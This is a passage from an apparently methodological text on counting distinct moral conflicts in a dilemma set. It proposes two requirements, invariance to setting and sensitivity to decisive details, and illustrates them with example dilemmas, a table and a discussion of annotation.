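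Passing the test shows that a text contains a conflict, at least in the translation, but not which conflict it is. For example, a woman knows that her brother cheated in an exam and must decide whether to report him. If d means that he cheated and t means that she reports him, loyalty is "not t" and honesty is "if d, then t", exactly the formulas for text A. The common-cold version of A also has these formulas, because the solver treats every duty as absolute. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding cannot express that one duty outweighs another, and suggest giving the duties weights. Until someone tries that, the test can remove texts that shouldn't be in the count, but it can't group the remaining texts by conflict.

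### Two requirements for a valid count

Any measure of how many conflicts a set contains, whether it uses records, a classifier or embeddings, should meet two requirements:

- **Setting requirement:** the score stays the same when only the setting changes.
- **Detail requirement:** the score changes when only a decisive detail changes.

Neither the setting requirement nor the detail requirement is enough alone, because a score that is always 1 meets the first and a count of different texts meets the second. Texts A to D show how to apply both requirements together, using records that contain the two values, the agent's role and the probability of harm.

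| Pair | What changes | Correct answer | Records | Words in common (Jaccard index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | mainly the setting | same conflict | match | 0.13 |
| A and C | a decisive detail | different conflicts | differ | 0.96 |
| A and D | the conflict, within medicine | different conflicts | differ | 0.21 |

The records for A and C differ because C has no risk of harm. The four texts form three groups, with an effective number of 2.8. No word-overlap threshold can give this result, because one low enough to join A and B would also join A to C and D.

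B isn't a perfect test of the setting requirement, because it also differs from A in consent and in the number of people at risk. A cleaner retelling would be: "An accountant learns that her client, who has asked for secrecy, has a boiler that could injure his tenant. Should she tell the tenant?" The common-cold version of A is a harder test of the detail requirement. Records that contain only the value pair separate A from C but not A from its common-cold version, so they need a field for how serious the harm is.

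The size of an edit must not predict whether it is decisive. If every change of setting in the test rewrites the whole text and every decisive change adds one word, a score could pass just by being higher for nearly identical texts. The test therefore needs one-word changes of setting, such as a new name for the patient, and decisive changes in completely new wording, such as C retold about a priest.

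Before a measure can be checked, people have to agree on the right answers. Annotators who don't know the purpose of each edit should judge whether it changes a decisive detail. If they disagree, as philosophers do over the loop version of the trolley problem, the pair belongs in a separate list of disputed cases. With 100 agreed pairs for each requirement, the success rate of a measure that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The success rates for the two requirements should stay separate, because an average would hide the fact that a measure always gives the same answer.

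The experiment by Susilo and colleagues comes close to the part of this test that concerns setting, and the NevIR benchmark comes close to the part that concerns details. Applying both requirements to one measure on dilemmas is a proposal, as is a record that combines the value pair with decisive details. However, value labels, checks by several models and the logic test have all been tried on dilemmas.

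The test also works on a whole set of dilemmas. If people agree that 50 dilemmas pose 50 different conflicts, moving each dilemma to a new setting should leave the count at 50. Adding a twin of each dilemma that differs in one decisive detail should then raise the count to 100, as long as no twin repeats a conflict already in the set.
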